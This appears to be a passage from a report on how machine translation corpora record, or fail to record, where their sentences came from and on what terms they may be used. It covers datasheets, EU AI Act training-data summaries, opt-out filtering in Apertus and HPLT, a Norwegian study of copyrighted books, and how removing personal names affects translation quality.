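A license or opt-out protects a translator only if the people who later train on the text can see it. Developers who download a corpus from OPUS learn little about where its sentences came from or on what terms they may use them. For example, on the OPUS page for HPLT, a corpus that a European research consortium extracted from web crawls, the maintainers state that "we do not own any of the text" and that they offer only files they believe they are free to redistribute.

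A rights holder who objects has to email the maintainers, give contact details, name the copyrighted work, and describe the infringing material precisely enough for the maintainers to find it. If the request is legitimate, the maintainers remove the affected sources from the next release. This can work for an owner like the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose text made up a whole corpus. A freelancer whose manual supplied 300 sentences to a crawl of hundreds of millions would first have to find those sentences.

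The license label can also mislead developers into thinking that the translations are free to use. The page lists HPLT under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that owners use to give up all their rights. But Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), who built the latest version, explain in *HPLT 3.0* that CC0 covers only the metadata and annotations they added. They neither claim nor grant any rights in the text, and they leave users to check what the law in their country allows. They also state that a large part of the crawled content is expressly copyrighted or has terms that don't allow redistribution or training, and that another large part has no stated terms.

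### How a text loses its history

The origin of a sentence becomes harder to trace each time somebody copies or merges the corpus that contains it. For the NLLB corpus, Meta's researchers found matching sentences in web crawls and many smaller collections, but released only metadata describing the matches. The Allen Institute for AI used the metadata to rebuild the text and published it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. OPUS then converted the rebuilt text to its own formats. A sentence from a Bible website may therefore have passed through a crawler, Meta, the Allen Institute and OPUS before a developer downloads it.

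The Allen Institute put its own license on the No Language Left Behind collection, requiring only credit. AllenAI's *Dataset Card for No Language Left Behind* adds that users are also bound by the terms of each original source. Nobody can look up the terms of every web page behind billions of sentence pairs.

Merging can also hide which sentences are translations of which. Like de Gibert and colleagues, the builders of OPUS's *MultiParaCrawl v9b* paired sentences in different languages that were matched to the same English sentence. This corpus and two similar ones make up 7.7% of the sentence pairs in OPUS. In an Estonian–Irish pair made this way, the Estonian and the Irish may both be translations from English, or the English may be a translation of one of them. If the owner of the Estonian text has it removed from the original English–Estonian corpus, somebody also has to remove it from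 the derived one.

### Missing and wrong licenses

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the largest check of license labels, covers datasets for fine-tuning LLMs. Lawyers and machine learning researchers traced 1,858 datasets in 44 widely used collections. Only 4.4% of the datasets involve translation, although 2.5% contain text from OpenSubtitles.org.

In one audit, GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code gave no license for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The auditors searched the papers and code repositories by hand and reduced that share to 31%. The licenses the sites did give were often wrong. The auditors judged them too permissive in 16% to 29% of cases, depending on the site, often because someone had mistakenly applied the license for a project's code to its data.

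Hugging Face, for example, labeled 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The auditors confirmed this for 176, found that 122 were restricted to non-commercial or academic use, and could find no license for the remaining 164. A company that relied on these labels would break the dataset creator's terms for about a quarter of the datasets.

Even a correct license label records only what the dataset's creator declared. Mahari and colleagues note that most creators seem to assume that they alone own their datasets, but whether they do depends on where the text came from. The creators of JW300 also declared a license, but it did not bind the Jehovah's Witnesses, who had published the text.

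### Datasheets and data statements

Researchers have proposed standard forms for documenting a dataset's origin and contents. Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the best known in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what people should use it for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it.

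Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed a similar form for language data, the data statement, in the same year. A data statement records why the creators chose the texts, which variety of the language the texts contain, who the speakers and annotators were, and in what situation people spoke or wrote. Recording the language variety would have exposed the missing eastern dialect in the Lombard corpora. The term "speaker" is ambiguous for parallel text, because the writer of the original and the translator are usually different people.

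Costa-jussà, Creus and colleagues (2020), in *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets*, adapted Gebru's datasheet form to machine translation. They found that nobody had completed a datasheet for a translation corpus in the two years since Gebru's proposal. Corpus builders rarely had a reason to return to old work, so the new version is for people who use a corpus and want to document it for others.

The new questions cover whether the text is formal or informal, whether the corpus covers its languages equally, what share of the data is synthetic, whether there is evidence of gender or other bias, and whether anyone made money from the corpus. They also cover whether the people involved consented, whether they can withdraw consent, and whether a change in the law could end the right to use the data.

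None of the questions covers who translated the text, which language was the original, or how the builders matched the sentences. Costa-jussà and colleagues also dropped the original question about who took part in the collection and how they were paid, because an outside user is unlikely to know. They were probably right, but that question was the closest to the translators' complaint.

### A datasheet for Europarl

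Costa-jussà and colleagues filled in their form for Europarl. The first four rows below summarize their answers, and the others add what a translator or a developer worried about bias would want to know.

| Question | Is it on the adapted form? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the corpus, and who paid for it? | Yes | Philipp Koehn's group at the University of Edinburgh, with EU research funding |
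| What does it contain? | Yes | European Parliament debates up to November 2011 in 21 languages, with up to two million sentence pairs per language pair |
| On what terms may people use it? | Yes | The distributors know of no copyright restrictions |
| Does it contain synthetic text? | Yes | No |
| How many speakers are men? | Only as a general question about bias | Men spoke 67% of the sentences in the English–French part |
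| How did the builders match the sentences? | No | With a standard program that compares sentence lengths |
| Which language did the speaker use? | No | A language tag shows this for some speeches |
| Did the translator work from the speech itself or from a version in a third language? | No | **Nobody can answer this from the corpus** |
| Who translated each sentence, and was this person on the staff or a contractor? | No | **Nobody can answer this from the corpus** |
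| What did the translator earn? | No, the adapted form leaves out pay | **Nobody can answer this from the corpus** |
| Did the translator agree to this use? | Only as a general question about consent | **Nobody can answer this from the corpus** |

The Parliament may have records of who translated what, but nothing in the corpus links a sentence to them. Costa-jussà and colleagues answered the question about consent only for the politicians, whose speeches are public acts, and their answer doesn't mention the translators.

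Answers from outsiders can also be wrong. The researchers wrote "Apparently, there is not" when asked whether there was evidence of bias, for example toward a gender, though they added that political bias was possible. Yet their references include the paper by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, the source of the 67% in the table. They also list Lithuanian twice among Europarl's languages and leave out Greek. The mistakes are small and the document is useful, but a developer who trusted the answer on bias would have no reason to count words or speakers.

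### Records for each sentence pair

A datasheet describes a corpus as a whole, so it can't help anyone find a particular translation. Some recent corpora also keep a record for every sentence pair.

The Allen Institute's version of the NLLB corpus gives each sentence pair a score for how closely the two sentences match. It also gives the source of each sentence and the estimated probability that it is in the right language. If a sentence came straight from a Common Crawl file, the record includes its web address. The data card's example pairs a sentence in Acehnese with one in Balinese, two languages of Indonesia. The address for the Balinese sentence points to Deuteronomy 31:6 on a Bible website, and the name of the crawl file shows that the crawler saved the page on 19 February 2020. The Acehnese sentence came from an earlier corpus, ParaCrawl, and has no address.

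If the owner of the Bible website asked for its text to be removed, a short program could find every sentence pair with the site's address. The same search wouldn't work for the publisher of the Acehnese text, because the record shows only which corpus the text came from.

The first version of HPLT gives the web addresses of both sentences in each pair. De Gibert and colleagues also recorded the crawl, a score for how likely the two sentences are to be translations of each other, and a short code that identifies each sentence. When the same pair appeared on several websites, they kept one copy with all the addresses. The pairs are not individually dated, but the name of the crawl gives a rough date.

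The second version of the HPLT dataset, which Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, records the date and time the crawler visited each page. It also includes versions of the parallel text that show which documents the sentences came from, so a user can in principle trace a translation to a page as it looked on a particular day.

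These records let corpus builders respect some opt-outs after a crawl. Burchell and colleagues checked each page's address against the robots.txt files the crawlers had saved, and left forbidden pages out of the cleaned version. For the Internet Archive's crawls, which often ran for several years, Oepen and colleagues combined every version of a site's robots.txt from the whole crawl, so a site that banned crawlers for only part of that time is excluded for the whole period.

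In the second version, the check looked only for rules that applied to all crawlers or named Common Crawl's or the Internet Archive's, so a publisher who blocked only OpenAI's crawler would still have its pages in the corpus. The Amsterdam court's strict view of opt-outs suggests that this may be lawful, but it is probably not what the publisher wanted.

The information builders keep at the start determines what they can filter out later. HPLT's builders started from the pages' original code, so they could remove pages that showed signs of an automatic translation tool. The NLLB data came partly from files that contained only the extracted text. Its data card therefore warns that some of the translations are machine-made and that nobody filtered them out systematically.

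Web addresses also let developers audit a corpus without reading it or knowing its languages. Burchell and colleagues counted the most common websites and phrases for each language. The larger parallel corpora had a lot of hotel content and legal notices, while the smaller ones had more local news. In the latest version, Oepen and colleagues found up to 25 languages for which more than half of the documents came from biblical websites.

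None of these records includes a translator's name or the page's license, and they are not always stored with the text. In OPUS's copy of the NLLB data, the web addresses are in the XML files for each language and the matching scores are in separate alignment files, so a developer who takes only the sentences gets neither.

### Who fills in the forms?

Researchers often cite datasheets but seldom complete them. According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), the papers that proposed datasheets and model cards, a similar form for models, have more than 2,000 citations each. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) took 25 popular datasets from each of four sites, including Hugging Face and Kaggle, and checked their download pages for a list of items drawn mostly from the datasheet questions. Very few datasets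 had more than half of the items.

| Information on the download page | Share of datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| What people have already used the data for | 95% |
| License and terms of use | 79% |
| How the creators obtained the data | 53% |
| How they cleaned or labeled it | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Who collected it and what they earned | 8% |
| Whether people in the data had consented | 5% (of 38 datasets about people) |
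| What the data should not be used for | 2% |

The items at the bottom are the ones that matter most to translators. For consent, 5% means two datasets out of 38.

The study is limited because it covers machine learning datasets in general, and popular datasets tend to be old. Rondina and colleagues also deliberately ignored the papers that describe the datasets, though those papers may contain some of the missing information. The work dates from 2023 or earlier, so practice may have improved since.

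Of the four sites that Rondina and colleagues compared, two had license information for every dataset, while Hugging Face had it for only 48%. The researchers attribute such differences to whether a site has a standard field for the information. OPUS could document parallel text better by adding fields for the original language and for who translated it, even if many contributors could only answer "unknown".

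There is less evidence on whether documentation changes what people do. Rondina and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Karen Boyd, which found that datasheets help machine learning engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data. An engineer who notices a problem may still use the corpus to meet a deadline.

Corpus builders seem to act on what they find in their own data. In more than 20 languages of HPLT's second version, at least a quarter of the documents came from Wikipedia, often because several crawls had saved the same pages. For the third version, the builders removed duplicates across all the crawls in every language except English, Russian and Chinese, and the number of languages with that much Wikipedia text fell to seven. Masakhane's move away from JW300 also began with a copyright notice on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. In both cases, the people who read the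 information wanted to act on it.

Developers who expect a lawsuit have a reason to document less. Mahari and colleagues attribute the decline in documentation partly to the size of modern datasets and partly to closer copyright scrutiny, which makes it risky to acknowledge sources. A company that lists OpenSubtitles among its training data gives the studios stronger evidence than any membership test could. Developers are therefore least likely to complete voluntary forms in the cases where translators most need them.

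### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. It also covers free, open-source models, which are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties. It does not apply to those who publish only a corpus, as OPUS does.

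The European Commission issued a template for the summary of training data in July 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and describe data they licensed privately, data they crawled, data from their users and synthetic data. For crawled text, they must list the top 10% of website domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. They must also explain how they respected opt-outs.

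Like any list of corpora, the summary would help a subtitler whose work is in OpenSubtitles more than an agency with private translation memories, because the provider usually has to describe those memories only in general terms. A small newspaper in Lombard would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains, even if it supplied much of the Lombard text. The template also describes data by dataset and website, so it can't show whether a particular translation was included.

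Dedicated translation systems will mostly escape the duty. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggests a rough test, which is whether the model can generate language, images or video and took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train. A common estimate for the number of operations is

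$$6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

The reference language models from Oepen and colleagues have 2.15 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. That works out to about $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and the threshold is nearly 80 times higher. Dedicated translation systems are often even smaller. An LLM with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, well above the threshold.

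A very large system that only translates could pass the computation threshold and still not count as general-purpose. The guidelines treat a model that only transcribes speech as too narrow, however much computation its training took, and the same reasoning should apply to translation. A chatbot that also translates clearly counts. A company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model for translation normally takes on the duty only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation, and then only for the data it added.

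Translators may therefore learn more about a general chatbot's training data than about that of an engine built entirely from translations. This follows from the Act's concern with powerful models, but it is odd because translators' work matters most to the translation engine.

Article 10 of the Act also requires developers to examine training data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. But the rule applies only to high-risk systems, and Moorkens and Jannet point out that LLMs used for translation aren't currently in that category.

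The class depends mainly on what a system is for. The Act lists uses such as hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, policing and asylum decisions, but not translation. Even within those fields, a system that only prepares material for a human decision can be exempt, and the Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example.

The exemption makes sense for a tool that helps a clerk sort letters, but it is harder to defend when an official uses a machine translation of an asylum seeker's statement to judge her credibility. If the system turns "my friend was arrested" into a sentence about a man and a later document shows that the friend was a woman, the official may wrongly conclude that the applicant contradicted herself. Someone who had checked the training corpus for gender bias could have anticipated this error.

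The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring and asylum. The delay would affect translation little, because most translation systems are outside the rules. The proposal kept the duty to publish a training summary.

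## Can a translation system be trained only on permitted text?

With good records, a developer could keep only the text whose owners permit its use. For the official languages of the EU and the UN, this leaves enough text to build a working translation system, though one trained mostly on official documents. For most other languages there isn't enough permitted text, and developers instead add small permitted corpora to models already trained on web crawls. Even the most careful recent projects use some text without asking its owners.

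### Text that public bodies give away

The European Commission's translation memories, the UN documents and Europarl are free of charge and supply about 2.2 billion of the sentence pairs in OPUS, or 2% of the collection. This small share is still useful because the Commission's memories alone average about five million sentence pairs for each of the 276 combinations of the EU's 24 languages. Tiedemann and colleagues consider one million a good base for a dedicated system.

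But neither the EU nor the UN routinely translates into Yoruba, Quechua or Lombard. Developers who want permitted text in such languages have to ask for it or pay for it.

### Asking the owners

In *CorIL*, Bhattacharjee, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a parallel corpus of English and ten Indian languages, including Dogri, Kashmiri and Sindhi, which have very little digital text. They used openly licensed material and asked copyright owners for permission to use the rest. Those who agreed included India's National Health Portal, the government magazine *Yojana*, a publisher and three private individuals. For Sindhi, the team typed textbooks by hand and converted files from an outdated page-layout program. Agencies and freelancers then translated the sentences, sometimes by correcting machine translations, and staff linguists checked them.

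The corpus has 713,500 sentence pairs by one of the paper's counts and 772,000 by another. About 40% of the sentences were first written in one of the smaller Indian languages, so the corpus is less influenced by English than most.

The owners who agreed were mostly public bodies, and most of the text is about government or health. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained three existing translation models further on it. The BLEU score of one model, BhashaVerse, rose from 60 to 83 on Hindi–English health sentences. A score of 83 is very high and probably reflects how formulaic the text is. On FLORES, which covers general subjects, its Hindi–English score fell from 44 to 38. All three models scored lower on FLORES than before when translating into English. When they translated from Hindi into other Indian languages, their FLORES scores often stayed about the same or rose slightly.

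### Paying for new translations

A buyer who commissions translations can settle the rights and get the translators' consent to training before work starts. Meta did this for NLLB-Seed, in which professionals translated 6,000 sentences from English Wikipedia into 39 languages. OLDI Seed, the Lombard corpus that Signoroni and Rychlý found almost free of errors, was developed from NLLB-Seed.

Google's version, *SMOL* (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), is larger, with 6.1 million words of commissioned translation into 115 languages. One part consists of 863 English sentences that together contain 5,519 common words. A program picked out the sentences that covered the most words still missing, and a researcher chose among them and edited them. Without the researcher, the program tended to select web spam such as "Sell hand mood situation connect proper decision today spread true."

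The other part consists of up to 584 short documents per language. An LLM wrote the English originals from prompts that varied the topic, tone and speaker. One prompt was to write as a mother talking to her son, a kind of speech that parliaments and ministries don't produce.

Caswell and colleagues then fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on these texts and an older list of translated words. They measured quality with chrF, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's short character sequences match those of a reference translation. The average score rose from 35.6 to 39.4 for the languages in the sentence part, and from 36.9 to 41.0 for those in the document part. For 38 languages where they could compare systems, the fine-tuned model scored 42.1, Google Translate 43.2 and Meta's largest NLLB model 40.0. Giving the original Gemini ten well-chosen SMOL examples with each request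 produced more than half of the gain without fine-tuning.

The method worked only for translation out of English. For translation into English, the model had to produce the same English sentence from up to 115 languages, and it memorized those sentences and got worse at everything.

At a hypothetical rate of 10 cents a word, SMOL would cost $610,000, or about $5,300 per language. A million pairs of the same average length, enough for a dedicated system, would cost $1.4 million for a single language. The 10,000 pairs that can be enough for an LLM would cost $14,000. Commissioning translations is therefore affordable mainly for developers who start from an LLM. This brings back the problem of permission, because Gemini had been trained on a vast amount of other text before it was trained on SMOL. CorIL has the same problem, since the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues improved with it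 include NLLB, which was trained on mined web pages.

### Removing text whose owners object

Developers can't realistically ask millions of websites for permission, but they can leave out the ones that refuse. Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt file as it stands on the day of the crawl, so a page saved in 2016 stays in the archive even if the site has since banned AI crawlers.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open LLMs whose developers applied websites' later refusals of AI crawlers to earlier crawls. The models come from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and Switzerland's national supercomputing center. The developers listed the million English and million non-English web domains that supplied the most text and downloaded their robots.txt files in January 2025. They then deleted everything from the 2013–2024 crawls that those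 files closed to AI crawlers. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the tokens were not English. The developers added parallel text, from Europarl and a corpus called ParaDocs, only in the last tenth of training.

The rule still treats silence as permission. It keeps text from sites that have gone offline or were too small to make the list, and from owners who forbid mining only in their terms of use, as the Jehovah's Witnesses did. The data also still includes text from sites that have opted out since January 2025.

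Copies on other sites also get through. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, applied the same kind of filter to a collection of English web pages. The share of documents that had a 50-word passage in common with a *New York Times* article fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, mostly because other sites had republished the articles.

As a second safeguard, Apertus's training program leaves about 2% of tokens out of the prediction error it tries to reduce. The model never learns to predict those tokens from that text, so it can't easily recite the whole. The developers planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and report that the method prevented word-for-word recall. This would help a developer facing a claim like GEMA's over song lyrics. It also removes the best evidence a copyright owner could have found by testing the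 model, but owners can still check Apertus's training data because the developers published the scripts that rebuild it.

On six tests of language understanding, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5%, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size (67.3%). On seven tests of factual knowledge it was well behind, at 58.9% against 66.7%. The two models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of respecting opt-outs, and the tests don't measure translation.

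### What the missing text is worth

Fan and colleagues, several of whom worked on Apertus, measured the effect of excluding opted-out pages by training two otherwise identical English models with 1.5 billion parameters. The model trained with those pages averaged 42.5% on ten general tests, and the one trained without them averaged 42.8%. Removing another 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6%. The model trained without the opted-out pages did worse on facts from tables and lists and on spotting falsified claims. In a separate experiment, adding opted-out medical pages late in training improved medical knowledge.

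Fan and colleagues attribute the small loss to republished articles and to the many smaller sites that cover the same news. That explanation doesn't apply to a small language, which may have only one newspaper and no other news source.

Norwegian is nearer to that situation. In late 2023, organizations of Norwegian rights holders asked the government for compensation if developers used their works, and the culture ministry asked the National Library to measure what the works contribute. For that project, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained 17 models with seven billion parameters each. The basic dataset had 40 billion words from web crawls, Wikipedia, government reports, computer code and books out of copyright. The extended dataset had 82 billion, including 27 billion from copyrighted books and newspapers.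 They trained models on both datasets for the same number of steps, starting some from scratch and some from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English.

The researchers tested nine skills, including translation, with 28 tasks and added up the nine scores. The translation test used sentences from Tatoeba, a collection that volunteers translate, in all directions between English and the two written forms of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk.

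| Model | Translation, without the books and newspapers | Translation, with them | All nine skills, without | All nine skills, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 41.6 | 40.2 | 414.0 | 441.8 |
| Started from Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 42.5 | 480.3 | 483.0 |
| From scratch, then instruction tuning | 58.8 | 54.6 | 445.4 | 458.4 |
| From Mistral 7B, then instruction tuning | 49.8 | 47.7 | 503.4 | 503.9 |

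The copyrighted works raised the total score by 6.7% for the model trained from scratch, with large gains in summarizing and Norwegian grammar, but by only 0.6% for the model that started from Mistral. In translation, the model trained without them did better in three of the four comparisons. But when the researchers ranked the models task by task instead of adding up scores, the models trained with the copyrighted works did slightly better in translation too, so the works probably made little difference to it.

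The researchers also trained the basic model further on one kind of material at a time. Newspapers raised its translation score from 41.6 to 52.9, while translated books lowered it to 37.0. The newspaper result is hard to trust, because the score was only 40.0 when they used books and newspapers together. The poor result for translated books is not very surprising, since the model saw the Norwegian translations without their originals and couldn't learn from them how the two languages correspond.

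The study doesn't show what a translation system would lose by training only on permitted text. Its basic dataset included ordinary web crawls, which contain plenty of copyrighted text, so it compared a normal web-trained model with one also trained on a national library's collection. The extended dataset also had about 15 billion more words of other material, because the researchers kept the proportions between languages constant, and some of the 6.7% may come from those extra words. A dedicated translation system also learns from sentence pairs, which neither dataset was meant to supply. A more direct test would be to train the same translation system first on permitted text, such as Europarl and the Commission's memories, then on that text plus an equal amount of subtitles, and compare the two versions on everyday speech.

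Rights holders can dispute the terms of their permission after giving it, as some did after the Norwegian study. The rights holders had consented to the research, and the team never planned to release the models that used their books. It did plan to release the basic dataset, for which it held redistribution agreements. When some rights holders saw the results, they demanded a new interpretation of those agreements. The team had to remove about a billion words of newspaper text and train new models, which performed about as well as the old ones.

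### Names in the sentences

Permission from the copyright owner doesn't cover personal data about the people a text mentions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about an identified or identifiable person, including a patient's name in a hospital letter, an email address on a crawled page and a politician's name in Europarl.

Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR, so Moorkens and Jannet overstate the rule when they write that developers need the person's explicit consent. A developer can also rely on a legitimate interest, unless the person's own interests outweigh it. Processing health data is generally banned, with a list of exceptions. People can also object to the use of their data or have it corrected, but developers can hardly act on such requests once a model has been trained on the data.

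Developers usually deal with personal details by removing them before training. The Apertus developers searched for email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced each with a marker. A search can find these details because they have a fixed form. The developers did not search math and code, where the same patterns often match harmless text. Names have no fixed form, so finding them takes a program that has learned to recognize names in context.

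The program also has to change both sides of a sentence pair in the same way. Suppose an agency wants to train on a hospital letter containing "The doctor examined Maria Korhonen" and the Finnish *Lääkäri tutki Maria Korhosen*. Finnish changes the ending of the surname because she is the object of the verb, so a program that searches both sides for "Korhonen" will leave the patient's name in the Finnish. A program that finds both forms can replace them with a neutral marker, but then the engine won't learn name endings from that pair. It can instead substitute another name, such as Liisa Virtanen, but it must then write *Virtasen* in the Finnish or it will teach the engine a grammatical mistake.

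Names also indicate gender. "María García is a teacher" becomes *María García es profesora* in Spanish. If a marker replaces the name, nothing in the English shows that the teacher is a woman, and the engine loses an example that could have taught it to use a woman's name to choose the feminine *profesora*. Replacing the name with a man's would make the Spanish wrong.

The average loss in quality is probably small. If one pair in ten contains a name and the tool mishandles one name in twenty (invented rates), it would damage 0.5% of the corpus, far less than the share of bad pairs in even the better crawled corpora. But the errors would all be in names, and a wrong name is a serious mistake in medical or legal translation.

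Replacing names doesn't always satisfy the law either. "The mayor broke her leg at the opening of the new bridge" identifies someone without naming her. The GDPR doesn't cover text in which nobody can recognize the person, but Moorkens and Jannet consider this standard too high to be practical in many cases. They add that anonymizing removes details, such as gender and origin, that researchers may need to test a model for discrimination. Choosing text that mentions few people is easier. CorIL's plan for health text, for instance, listed consent forms, information sheets and awareness material, not patients' records.

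### A different bias

Text that doesn't involve private people is mostly official prose, and a system trained only on it will write like an official. A Finnish system trained on parliamentary debates would rarely have encountered *olet*, the form of "you are" used with a friend. It would also still have the masculine default, since most Europarl speakers are men. Books out of copyright would widen the range of subjects, but they describe the working lives of men and women a century ago. Dropping the volunteer subtitles would therefore solve a consent problem but worsen bias, at least for everyday language.

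Commissioned text is the exception, because the buyer decides what goes into it. Saunders and Byrne improved gender accuracy with 388 sentences of this kind. A buyer could ask for text that mentions as many female mechanics as male ones, or for translators from eastern as well as western Lombardy. Caswell and colleagues acknowledge the limits of commissioning translations from English, as they did for SMOL. English originals encourage translations that sound like English, and they leave out subjects that matter only to speakers of the other language.

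### Who can afford permission

Asking an owner for permission takes about as much work for a small developer as for a large one. If a team needs permission from 200 owners and each takes five hours of letters and phone calls, that is 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. This would be a small burden for Google, but a volunteer group like Masakhane might spend the time and still be refused. CorIL has contributors from eleven institutions, and the Norwegian team had a national library with its own legal department. Large firms can also pay publishers for exclusive access, which would leave small teams with less text than they have now.

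Respecting opt-outs costs much less than getting consent, because a program does the filtering and the Apertus team gives its tools away. A rule that requires developers to honor refusals would therefore burden small teams far less than a rule that requires consent. If governments wanted to require consent, the cheapest way to protect small teams would be to pay once to have text cleared and then publish it. Anyone can already download CorIL, SMOL and Apertus, so a university group working on Dogri can start from text that somebody else has cleared.
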